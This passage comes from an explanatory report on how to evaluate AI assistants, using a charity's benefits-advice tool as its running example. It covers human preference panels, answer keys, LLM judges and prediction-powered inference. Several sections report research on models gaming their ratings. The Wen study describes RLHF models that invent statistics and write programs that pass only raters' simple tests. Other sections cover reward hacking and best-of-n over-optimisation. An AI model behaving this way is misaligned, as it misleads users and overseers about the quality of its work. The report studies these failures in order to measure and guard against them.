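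When people accept inaccurate advice, their health can suffer. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed 100 adults in Bangalore scripted chats with two medical chatbots about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots gave the same correct diagnosis, but one recommended the treatment in clinical guidelines and the other recommended what local doctors often prescribe instead, such as antibiotics for the cold. When asked whose advice they would accept, 54% mostly chose the second. With 100 people, that could easily be an even split, but a panel that recognised good medicine would have rejected the antibiotics by a wide margin.

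Another 100 people saw the guideline advice with a short explanation added, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and a cold isn't one. Preferences shifted towards the guideline advice, although the treatment hadn't changed. So if tenants dislike a correct answer, the charity may only need to explain the rule better, and training the assistant on their first reaction would be a mistake.

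The planted-error test directly checks whether caseworkers choose accurate answers. The manager takes ten correct answers, pairs each with a copy that gives the wrong deadline, and mixes these pairs in with the others. Caseworkers who choose the correct version only six times in ten are mostly not checking deadlines, so their votes on other pairs are weak evidence of whether the deadlines are right.

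### Errors that raters miss

Training makes missed errors more serious because it rewards the answers that contain them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two models of 7 billion parameters, very small by today's standards. One answered questions about long passages and the other wrote computer programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups worked through 250 questions. The researchers compared people's approval with the known right answers before and after training.

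| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before | Wrong answers that raters accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they show wrong answers to the same questions becoming more convincing. The trained model invented statistics to support its answers, chose quotations selectively and argued more consistently for the wrong option.

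Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The model learned to write tangled programs that passed such tests but failed harder ones. One program passed every test its raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easier to see.

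When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose and the model misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward was at fault. The tight time limits also matter, and caseworkers who look up each rule would miss fewer errors, but the same problem would arise with any check they routinely skip.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a study of newer models, suggests that experts can judge accuracy well when they can work out the answer themselves. It tested AI tutors for the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school. The tutors used models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Fifty-one experienced human tutors made 2,028 comparisons of the AI tutors' lesson plans, judging among other things whether the examples and answer keys were accurate. Separately, students using the AI tutors could press a button to dispute how the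 software had marked a practice answer.

In maths, the AI tutors that the experts rated as more accurate also tended to receive fewer disputes. The rank correlation across 12 tutors was 0.895, where 1 means identical rankings. For verbal questions it was 0.406, which could be chance, partly because students disputed 120 of nearly 24,000 answers. A disputed answer may be correct, and a student who believes a wrong answer won't dispute it.

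### Tuning too hard to an imperfect rating

The results from Wen and colleagues are an example of over-optimisation, in which a system tuned hard to an imperfect rating exploits the gap between the rating and real quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example, in which an assistant can write three possible answers to a question:

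| Answer | How often the assistant writes it | True quality | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad but appealing | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The rating looks sound on ordinary output, since it puts the good answer well above the mediocre one. The bad answer might be a confident letter with the wrong deadline, and a panel that rated one draft for each of 60 questions would see it about once. Now suppose that the software uses best-of-n selection, keeping the highest-rated of several drafts. One can calculate what happens from the table:

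| Drafts per question | Average rating | Average true quality | Questions that get the bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 87% |

In the table, the rating keeps rising with the number of drafts, but true quality peaks at around four. At first, choosing the highest-rated draft mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. With 100 drafts, at least one is almost always the bad answer, which gets chosen because the rating slightly overvalues it.

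Tuning to inaccurate ratings doesn't always lower quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a rating which is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly, so tuning to it does no harm. The harmful errors are those that favour something the system can produce more of, such as length or flattery. They can also affect a team that only chooses between sets of instructions. In one case the paper describes, nobody changed the model's weights, but a rewritten prompt raised a score for how well the model's reasons matched the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model was copying the expected wording and had become no more precise at finding defects.

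Careful raters can't close the gap completely. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy experiment in which an imaginary rater who never made a mistake compared the right response to each of eight prompts with two randomly chosen wrong ones. The reward model and the model trained on it still ended up far from ideal, partly because the rater had never compared most of the wrong responses; real panels leave far more answers unrated.

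Aouad and colleagues found in a mathematical model that the amount of tuning ratings allow grows only slowly with the number of ratings. It also depends on how many of the rated answers are relevant to a new question, which should help an assistant with a narrow job.

Fresh ratings also help, because the panel then sees the answers the tuned system has learned to write. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, although each round brings a smaller gain. After each round of tuning, the charity could have the caseworkers rate new answers while someone else checks 20 or 30 of them against the regulations. If ratings keep rising but accuracy stops improving, the charity should go back to the previous version.

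### Would other people prefer the same answers?

The standard test is to show the answers to people whose ratings weren't used in the tuning. OpenAI did this in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT trained on the preferences of about 40 contractors. A second group of contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate as the first, which showed that the model hadn't simply learned the tastes of particular individuals. But both groups came from the same suppliers and did the same kind of work, so the test gave little evidence of how other kinds of people would choose.

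Preferences can differ widely even within one profession. In the study by Sevgi and colleagues, nine eye specialists compared AMIE's answers with those of the human doctors who had written the cases, without knowing which was which. One consultant, one fellow and one resident judged each case, so every grade saw the same 100 pairs of answers. Consultants preferred AMIE's answer in 36% of cases, fellows in 55% and residents in 67%. A panel of only residents would have shown a clear preference for AMIE that the consultants did not share.

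Before seeing AMIE's answers, the residents made the right first diagnosis in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for the consultants. This makes it less likely that the residents were easier to impress because they knew less. Doctors at different career stages may want different things from an answer. With only three people in each grade, one or two unusual raters could also explain much of the gap in preferences.

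Professional raters don't always agree with experts either. Yan and colleagues report that human annotators' scores matched those of experts in the field about 70% of the time. That figure, from 2024, is an average, so it doesn't show whether the mismatches were over style or facts.

The charity could ask five caseworkers from another office to judge the same 40 pairs as the original five. Under the assumptions used earlier for the charity's win rates (a correlation of 0.24 and a spread of 8 points between raters), two such panels could differ by up to about 13 points by chance alone. If the first panel gives the revision 58% and the second gives it 50%, the manager learns little about whether the offices differ. A held-out panel this small can detect only gaps as large as the one between residents and consultants. The second panel is still worth having, because large gaps are the ones that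 should stop a rollout, and its ratings make the combined result more precise.

Ratings from the second office cannot replace ratings from tenants. Caseworkers who have read hundreds of such letters can only guess which would be clearer to a tenant, who has probably never read one.

### Do higher ratings go with better outcomes?

Woodrow and colleagues had no data on learning, but some newer studies measured both ratings and outcomes. In several of these studies, higher ratings did not go with better outcomes.

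*StudentBench* is the clearest comparison of expert ratings with learning. The experts' preferences separated most of the AI tutors from one another, with Anthropic's Opus models doing particularly well. Northcutt and colleagues also tested students before and after an hour with one of the tutors. Average gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 percentage points across 12 tutors with about 160 sessions each, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.755). Each average has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so 12 equally good tutors would typically show a gap of about 3.9 points between the highest and lowest averages, the same as the gap in the study.

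Opus 5 ranked tenth of the 12 for learning, although the experts preferred its plans to most of the others. With errors this large, the ranking means very little, and the study might also have missed real differences of a point or two. The experts judged only the lesson plans, while students spent the hour in conversation with the tutor. In maths, students whose tutors replied faster tended to do more correct practice. A better plan may still help, but an expert's preference for a plan doesn't establish that students will learn more from it.

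A large trial found that AI tools improved learning with no clear change in satisfaction. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) followed 7,200 students whose classes received AI tools either immediately or a term later. The students' own instructors designed the tools. The tools raised scores in exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). Satisfaction in course evaluations changed by −0.11 (95% interval −0.31 to 0.10), so it may have fallen or risen slightly, or stayed the same.

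When the researchers asked students directly about the AI tools, 16 times as many said the tools had improved their experience as said they had worsened it. The randomised comparison, however, found no sign that students were happier. The results may differ partly because two-fifths of the students answered the survey, and these may have been the keener ones, and partly because course evaluations cover everything from the lecturer to the timetable. Even so, a manager who saw only the survey would expect happier students.

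In the experiment reported in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), 84% of the patients who rated a health chatbot called it very helpful. Yet patients with access to it were less satisfied with their visit to the doctor, and the share who described communication as very smooth was 2 percentage points lower. But doctors found these patients better prepared. The paper suggests that the information may have raised patients' expectations of the visit. These ratings could all be accurate, because one is of the chatbot, one is of the visit and one is of the patient.

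Among the eye specialists, residents liked AMIE's answers most, but their diagnoses did not become measurably more accurate after they read its analysis. Their accuracy went from 90% to 89%, while consultants' rose from 83% to 87% and fellows' from 78% to 86%. However, residents had the least room to improve, and they rated a prose version of the analysis rather than the analysis itself.

In other studies, approval did accompany good outcomes. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025) had human tutors check every message an AI maths tutor drafted for pupils in five British schools. The tutors approved 76.4% of the messages with almost no changes, and in a trial with 165 pupils, those who received the messages did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. Pupils never saw the drafts the tutors rejected, so the trial can't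 show whether they would have learned less from those. In *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome*, Qin and Yu (2025) found that students who felt more in control of a lesson scored higher on the test afterwards. Feeling in control may have helped them learn, or abler students may have felt more in control to begin with.

### Which qualities can each group judge?

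| Quality | Best evidence | How the charity could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear wording, tone and layout | The people who will read the answer | Ask tenants which of two letters is easier to follow |
| Advice that fits the reader's circumstances | The people who have to act on it | Ask tenants what would stop them from doing it |
| Correct rules, deadlines and exceptions | Experts with the regulations open | Have a specialist mark each answer right or wrong |
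| Drafts that save caseworkers' time | Records of use | Time the work and count the edits |
| Better results for tenants | Outcome data | Record whether the right form arrived in time |

Experts can't replace users in the first two rows, because a benefits specialist may not realise that a tenant has no printer or stops reading at the phrase "mandatory reconsideration". The third row still needs experts, because a tenant who asks about a deadline doesn't know when it is.

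The last row is the hardest to fill. If 70% of tenants now send the right form in time, the charity would need to follow about 290 tenants per version to have a good chance of confirming a rise to 80%. That could take a small charity many months, and the rules might change in the meantime.

For a quicker test of an earlier step, the charity could give 20 tenants an answer from the old version and 20 others an answer from the new one, then ask each person which form to send and by when. A test of this size could detect a rise from 50% to 90% in correct replies, but not a small improvement. It also measures whether a tenant who reads a correct answer knows what to do next, which neither tenants' preferences nor a specialist's marking can show.

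## How do panel ratings differ from automated quality metrics?

The charity's developer can rewrite the assistant's instructions every afternoon, but the caseworkers can't judge 60 new pairs every evening. Developers therefore also use automated metrics, which score answers without a person judging each one. Another reason is the amount of text people would have to read. Dinc and Ardic (2026) estimate that four models' answers to 40 clinical cases would fill 1,600 to 2,000 pages (*Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*).

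| Measure | What it captures | Cost | Repeatability | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Wording shared with a reference answer | One written reference per question, then almost nothing | Exact | Low scores for correct paraphrases, high scores for small but serious errors |
| Accuracy | Match with a known answer | An expert's time to write and update the key | Exact, if the matching rule is fixed | Blind to everything outside the key |
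| Rubric check | Stated criteria that the answer meets | Writing the rubric, then a person or model to apply it | Depends on who applies it | Two readings of one criterion |
| Reward model | Predicted preference | Many ratings for training, then very little | Usually exact | Wrong scores for unfamiliar kinds of answer |
| LLM judge | One language model's verdict | A small charge per answer | Often high | Tastes that people don't share |
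| Panel | What these raters prefer | Hours of skilled time | Moderate | Shared biases and gaps in knowledge |

### Word overlap and answer keys

Text-overlap metrics compare an answer with a human-written reference. BLEU measures how many of the answer's words and short phrases also appear in the reference, and ROUGE does something similar for summaries. BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings, so a synonym can count as a match.

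Suppose the charity's reference sentence is "You have one month to challenge the decision". The wrong answer "You have two months to challenge the decision" shares six of its eight words with the reference (75%), while the correct answer "Send your challenge within a month" shares only two of its six (33%). A caseworker who knows the rule would choose the correct answer. Overlap scores are useful for checking that a standard paragraph appears word for word, but they are a poor way to compare two explanations.

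An answer key avoids this problem by limiting marking to the facts that matter. Someone lists the correct deadline for each of the 60 questions, and a program checks whether each answer contains it. The program gives the same answer the same mark every time, and a friendly tone doesn't affect the result. But it doesn't measure whether a tenant could follow the answer, and if a deadline changes, it will mark the old one as correct until somebody updates the key.

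A reward model trained on the caseworkers' choices is closer to an automated copy of the panel, and it inherits their shared biases. It is least trustworthy for testing an assistant that a developer has tuned against it, because of over-optimisation.

### When accuracy and physicians favour different models

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, directly compared an answer key with a panel. They used 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Sichuan, China. From a patient's test results and history, a model had to diagnose the type of infertility and its causes, choose a fertility treatment, pick a drug regimen and starting dose, and explain its reasoning.

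The researchers began with OpenBioLLM-8B, a small open medical model, and gave it supervised training on the records. They then trained one copy further with DPO and another with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to the same question and learns from those that score above the group's average. The score measured how well an answer matched the record on infertility type, treatment, regimen and dose.

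| Measure on the test records | Supervised model | With GRPO | With DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type correct | 92.57% | 92.57% | 92.20% |
| Treatment correct | 73.81% | 76.49% | 75.03% |
| Drug regimen correct | 63.70% | 62.36% | 60.90% |
| Average of these three | 76.69% | 77.14% | 76.04% |
| At least one recorded cause named | 87.45% | 89.40% | 41.29% |

GRPO's lead in average accuracy was 0.45 percentage points. The test set held a tenth of the records, about 820 patients, so the GRPO model matched the record on roughly 22 more treatments and 11 fewer regimens. The researchers didn't test these differences for significance, and a gap this small is close to a tie. Some changes were larger than the average suggests, such as the drop in the GRPO model's F1 score for standard sperm injection from 60.1% to 54.2%.

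For each of 100 cases, physicians then chose the best of three answers without knowing their sources: one from the supervised model, one from the GRPO model and one based on the treatment in the patient's record. They chose the supervised model's answer 51.2% of the time, the GRPO model's 26.2% and the recorded treatment 22.7%, where guessing would give each a third. When they chose one of the two models' answers, it was the supervised model's about 66% of the time. If each case counts as one observation, the 95% interval is about 56% to 77%, so these physicians did prefer the supervised model's answers to the GRPO model's.

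The paper doesn't report how many physicians took part, and it averages their 1–5 scores for each case before comparing the models, which hides whether they agreed. The published averages could look the same whether three physicians each slightly favoured the supervised model or one strongly favoured it and two were indifferent. The result is therefore weak evidence of what other fertility specialists would choose.

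On the 1–5 scale, the supervised model scored 4.17 for reasoning and 4.21 for treatment feasibility, while the GRPO model scored 4.08 and 4.09. Both differences were small and only just significant. The physicians saw no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy, the criterion closest to what the answer key measured, so their ratings roughly matched the key-based results on that point. They also found irrelevant or invented information more often in the answers of the model they preferred (18.6% vs 15.0%).

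Liu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that GRPO weakened the explanations because its score rewarded only the final decisions. The answer key also treats the recorded treatment as correct, but the physicians chose the answer based on that treatment least often. Several drug regimens can suit the same patient, so a model loses a mark for choosing a sensible one that differs from the record. The accuracy figure therefore measured how well a model reproduced one hospital's decisions, while the panel judged whether a plan was convincing and practical, and neither tested which model would lead to more pregnancies.

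The DPO result doesn't show how well training on a panel's preferences works, because its preference pairs came from the records. Every pair had the recorded answer as the winner and the supervised model's own output as the loser. No physician compared the two, and the physicians never saw the DPO model's answers. The DPO model's average accuracy fell by less than a point, while the share of its answers naming at least one recorded cause fell by more than half, a drop that the average alone would not have revealed.

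### Two judges, one rubric

For questions without an answer key, a team can write a rubric and have a language model, called an LLM judge, use it to rate responses. The judge still has to interpret the rubric, as the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues did, so the scoring is less objective than it looks.

Dinc and Ardic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o as judges to score four models' answers to 40 cases about blood-vessel treatment, with the same six-criterion rubric. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between the judges' scores was 0.153, so the scores varied more because of differences between the judges, both overall and on particular answers, than because of differences in answer quality that both judges' scores reflected.

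Most of the disagreement concerned Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Claude scored 431 out of 480 and GPT-4o scored 273. Gemini had sometimes answered a different case from the one in the question. Claude gave these answers partial credit for good medical reasoning, while GPT-4o gave them almost none. Either approach might suit a medical exam, but only GPT-4o's suits an assistant that advises real patients. One more sentence in the rubric could have settled this, and a pilot with a few answers deliberately matched to the wrong case would have shown that it was needed.

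The study had no human ratings, so it can't show which judge was closer to what clinicians think. Its results still give teams a reason to name the judge model whenever they report a rubric score. If the charity replaces its judge with a newer model, it should rescore the old answers before comparing them with the new ones.

### A judge that repeats itself

An automated judge's consistency is easy to test and can reach a level few people could match. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small models that run on local hardware, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 responses three times from 0 to 100. Nine people had also rated these responses. LLaMA gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of responses, and Qwen on 92.3%.

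The LLaMA and Qwen judges' scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.275 and 0.340, respectively), whereas two people's scores correlated at 0.967 on average. The judges' scores were also too high, by an average of 23 points for LLaMA and 9.5 for Qwen. This bias mostly cancels out when a manager compares two versions, but the weak correlation means that the judge often ranks answers in a different order from people.

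Averaging a person's repeated ratings removes some of the error when the ratings differ, but averaging an automated judge's scores doesn't remove a mistake it makes every time. Adding a second judge may not help much either. LLaMA's and Qwen's scores correlated more closely with each other (0.531) than either did with the people's ratings, so agreement between judges can come from shared errors.

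The judges' correlation with people varied widely by subject. On factual questions, it was 0.592 for LLaMA and 0.678 for Qwen. On writing, it was 0.156 and 0.132, and on mathematics, 0.026 and 0.506. A team that tests a judge on one kind of question can't assume that it will work on another.

These numbers are a reason to be cautious about judges' consistency, but they don't measure how well current judges perform. Both judges are small and old by late-2026 standards. A version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters wrote the responses, and half of them were 77 characters or shorter.

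### Judges that favour machine-written replies

LLM judges also have biases. *More Human, More Efficient* (Wang and Lee, 2026) lists several from earlier research, including preferences for answers in a particular position, longer answers and more visually appealing ones. A developer can deal with position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins twice, but a preference for machine-written text is harder to remove.

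*Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) compared two replies to each of 157 messages from prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic, one from the care team and one from a bot built on GPT-4. Three clinicians graded all 314 replies without knowing who or what had written them. They rated the care team's replies higher for completeness, correctness and clarity, and the bot's higher for empathy.

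Four language models then graded the replies with the same rubric. According to the paper, all four favoured the bot on all four criteria. Out of 20, GPT-4o gave the bot an average of 17.70 and the care team 15.83. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave them 15.05 and 13.14, and Llama 3.1 gave them 15.5 and 13.57. GPT-4's result is unclear because its published scores put the care team ahead, 19.45 to 17.7, which contradicts the paper's text.

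Hao and colleagues suspect that models recognise and reward their own style. GPT-4o is a close relative of the bot's model, but Gemini and Llama come from other companies, so the preference would have to be for machine-written text in general. Another possible explanation is that the judges favoured complete answers, while the care team often answered the most urgent question and asked the patient to phone about the rest. Clinicians may consider that good practice. All four judges are much older than the best models of late 2026.

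Not all models favour their own answers. In Dinc and Ardic's study, Claude and GPT-4o each ranked the other's answers above its own.

The judges also disagreed with one another about individual replies. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.07 and 0.18 for the judges, depending on the criterion, and between 0.53 and 0.81 for the clinicians. Some of the judges' disagreement comes from GPT-4o giving higher scores than Gemini, which lowers alpha. Still, judges can score the same side higher overall without agreeing on which replies are good.

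If an automated judge prefers machine-written text, that preference may cancel out when the charity compares two versions of its assistant, because a machine wrote both answers. It wouldn't cancel out if the developer had trained one version on the caseworkers' edits, because that version would sound more like a caseworker. The judge might then mark it down for the change the charity wanted. The manager can test for this by giving the judge 20 pairs in which a caseworker wrote one of the answers and comparing its choices with the panel's.

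### A simulated rater checked against three experts

Many teams combine human reviewers and LLM judges. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. Teaching experts helped write the criteria. The team then combined expert reviews, its own judgement and scores from an LLM judge, partly because the experts had little time and grew tired of repetitive rating.

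In *PanicToCalm*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2025) used a simulated rater to produce all their preference pairs for DPO. They were building a chatbot to help people during panic attacks, when it would be unreasonable to ask users to compare two replies. They first gave Llama 3 8B supervised training on 8,163 dialogues that GPT-4o mini wrote from people's accounts of panic attacks. GPT-4o then played a person having an attack, and the chatbot wrote ten candidate replies at each turn. GPT-4o scored the suitable replies for empathy and for how clearly they told the person what to do, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a preference pair. GPT-4o also judged whether the chatbot was right to move on to the next stage of the conversation. The process produced 19,103 pairs.

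To check the simulated rater, three experts chose between the replies in 50 pairs. Their majority choice matched GPT-4o's in 44 pairs (88%). With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 94%. If the same rate applied to all 19,103 pairs, the experts would have reversed about 2,300 labels, with an interval of roughly 1,100 to 4,500.

The experts' agreement with one another was lower, with a Gwet's AC of 0.415, which means two experts agreed about 71% of the time if the choice between two replies was balanced. The 88% is higher partly because the majority view of three experts is steadier than any one expert's. The test may also have been easier than it looks, since many pairs compared the best of several replies with the worst, so it is weaker evidence of whether GPT-4o can separate two good replies.

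Three people with counselling backgrounds and three who had lived with panic or anxiety disorders later compared the finished chatbot with GPT-4o. The counsellors preferred the chatbot in 66.0% of comparisons and GPT-4o in 30.3%. The people with lived experience were almost evenly split, preferring the chatbot in 41.7% and GPT-4o in 42.3%. The groups were very small and answered slightly different questions. Still, the earlier check had compared the simulated patient with experts, and here the people with lived experience chose the chatbot less often than the experts did, so a team that replaces users with a simulation should check it against users.

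### Training a judge on the panel's ratings

A team can also train or adjust a judge to copy the team's own raters. Wang and Lee tested this on 97 questions about the Singapore Prison Service. Seven small models answered each question, and human experts gave every answer two sets of scores, each rating six criteria from −2 to 2. Wang and Lee then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough for an ordinary graphics card, to predict the scores.

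Krippendorff's alpha was 0.577 with the trained judge. Among the larger models that the researchers only prompted, GPT-5-mini did best at 0.246, and GPT-5.2 reached 0.205. One reason may be that training teaches a judge how these raters use the scale. A prompted judge that ranks the answers correctly but scores each one a point lower than the raters do would have a lower alpha.

The 0.577 figure is probably too high. To enlarge their dataset, the researchers made altered copies of each example, with reworded instructions or missing words, before splitting the data into training and test sets, so a test example could be a near copy of a training example. Versions trained without the altered copies reached 0.43 to 0.44, which should be a fairer estimate and is still well above the prompted models.

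A panel of five may not have enough ratings to train even a small judge. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that needs fewer ratings. In the study, 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity, detail and correctness. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Seven people who judged 23 selected pairs showed the same pattern. So judges often agree on how two answers differ but weigh those differences differently, much as the phone and appeals caseworkers do.

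The researchers therefore left each judge's attribute verdicts alone and fitted new weights to outside labels. The formula is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Each d is +1 if the judge finds that A has more of an attribute and −1 if B does. Each w is that attribute's weight, and b is a constant. Suppose the caseworkers' past choices give a weight of 1.2 to a clear next step, 0.8 to covering exceptions and 0.3 to brevity, with b at zero. If answer A has the clearer next step and is shorter, but B covers more exceptions, the sum is 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7. The formula then predicts a 67% chance that a caseworker prefers A.

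New weights raised the judges' average agreement with the reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. With 256 labels from each data source, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning on all four judges that the researchers compared. With 32 labels, two of the four got slightly worse. The charity's 60 questions are near the bottom of the useful range, and the charity would have to use a handful of attributes instead of 87.

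The manager can read the weights, and a large weight on length would be a reason to look again at the panel. But weights can't correct a wrong verdict on an attribute, and judges agreed less about facts. When they chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. The charity should therefore still check deadlines against its answer key.

### Can a judge stand in for a rater?

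Two caseworkers may agree with each other no more than 70% of the time, so an LLM judge that agrees with the panel that often is not necessarily poor. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore proposes a test that compares the judge with each human rater. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test sets aside one caseworker at a time and compares that caseworker with the judge. For each pair of answers, the better of the two is the one who agrees with more of the other four caseworkers. Suppose that, over 100 pairs, the judge does better on 9, the caseworker does better on 15, and they tie on 76. Ties count for both, so the judge is at least as good as the caseworker on 85% of pairs, and the caseworker at least as good as the judge on 91%.

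The judge is 6 points behind this caseworker but can still win, because the test allows for the higher cost of people. The recommended allowance is 20 points for experts and 10 for crowd workers. The gap has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so it is significantly smaller than 20 and the judge wins. It would not win with the 10-point allowance. The test repeats this for every caseworker, corrects for multiple comparisons, and passes the judge if it wins against at least half of the caseworkers.

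A pass therefore means that a judge is an acceptable substitute given its price. The allowance can decide the result, so the charity should choose it before seeing the data. An allowance of 20 points seems too generous for answers that could lead to someone losing their home.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. For nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. No model passed on MT-Bench, in which three experts compared conversations with chatbots. MT-Bench is also the dataset most similar to the charity's task.

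*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for cases where different people rate different items. It draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls by more than 10% of the human disagreement. If the caseworkers' alpha is 0.24, their disagreement is 0.76, so the test allows alpha to fall by up to 0.076, to about 0.16.

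The study covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, sound and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each used its best prompting method. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. In MultiPref, a set of human choices between AI responses, agreement among people (alpha) was 0.28. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. So even with recent models, a team has to test the particular judge on its own task.

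Omar and colleagues advise using their test only if the human alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, because there was so little agreement for its answers to reduce. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs had an alpha below 0.2. A panel with an alpha of 0.24 only just qualifies, so the charity should make its question clearer before it looks for a judge.

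Passing also doesn't show that one judge can replace the whole panel, because the test compares the judge with a single rater, and the average of five raters is much more reliable than one. In simulations with two groups of raters, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed. A judge that always sided with the appeals caseworkers could therefore pass, and the results would no longer reflect the phone staff's standard.

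### Correcting a judge with a few panel ratings

A judge doesn't need to pass such a test to be useful. If the team measures the judge's error on a sample, it can subtract that error from the judge's result on a much larger set. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this and calculates the remaining uncertainty.

Suppose the charity has 2,000 past questions from clients. An LLM judge compares the new version's answers with the old version's and prefers the new one in 64% of pairs. On another 100 questions, drawn at random from the same period, both the judge and the panel compare the answers, with each of the five caseworkers taking 20 pairs. On these 100, the judge prefers the new version in 66% of pairs and the caseworkers prefer it in 57%. The judge is 9 points too favourable, so the corrected win rate is

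64% + (57% − 66%) = 55%

The error in this figure has two sources. One is the judge's result on the 2,000 pairs, and the other is the estimate of the judge's bias from the 100. Scoring a choice of the new version as 1 and of the old version as 0, the squared standard error is

variance of the judge's choices / 2,000 + variance of (caseworker's choice − judge's choice) / 100

The first part is 0.64 × 0.36 / 2,000, or 0.0001, which is small enough to ignore. The second depends on how often the judge and the caseworkers agree on individual pairs. If they agree on 69 of the 100, the differences have a variance of 0.31 − 0.09² = 0.302, and the standard error is 0.056. If they agree on 87, the variance is 0.13 − 0.09² = 0.122, and the standard error is 0.037.

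| Method | Win rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 pairs | 64% | 0.011 | 62% to 66% |
| Panel alone, 100 pairs | 57% | 0.050 | 47% to 67% |
| Corrected, 69% agreement | 55% | 0.056 | 44% to 66% |
| Corrected, 87% agreement | 55% | 0.037 | 48% to 62% |

The judge's own interval is the narrowest, but it describes only the judge's preferences. At 69% agreement, the corrected result is less certain than the panel's alone, so the manager would have done better to ignore the judge. In this example, the judge starts to help at about 76% agreement. At 87%, using the judge with the 100 panel-rated pairs gives a result about as precise as 184 panel-rated pairs would give alone.

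A refinement of the method reduces the harm from a weak judge by giving its results less weight. With the best weight, the standard error would be about 0.046 at 69% agreement and 0.034 at 87%. The weight has to be estimated from the same 100 pairs, so the real improvement would be a little smaller.

The correction brings the judge into line with the panel, even when the panel is wrong. If all five caseworkers have missed the new appeal deadline, the method will "correct" a judge that uses the right deadline. A judge also can't make up for having few raters. If caseworkers' win rates vary by 8 points, as in the earlier examples, the standard error for caseworkers in general is 0.051 with the better judge and 0.061 without it. Another 2,000 questions would barely change either figure.

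The method also depends on how the charity picks the 100 pairs. If it sends the caseworkers only pairs on which the judge's verdict seems uncertain, the judge's error on those may be very different from its error on the rest, and the correction may be wrong overall. The charity also needs a new sample of pairs each time it changes the assistant. If the next version writes longer answers and the judge gives more credit for length than the caseworkers do, a correction of 9 points will be too small.
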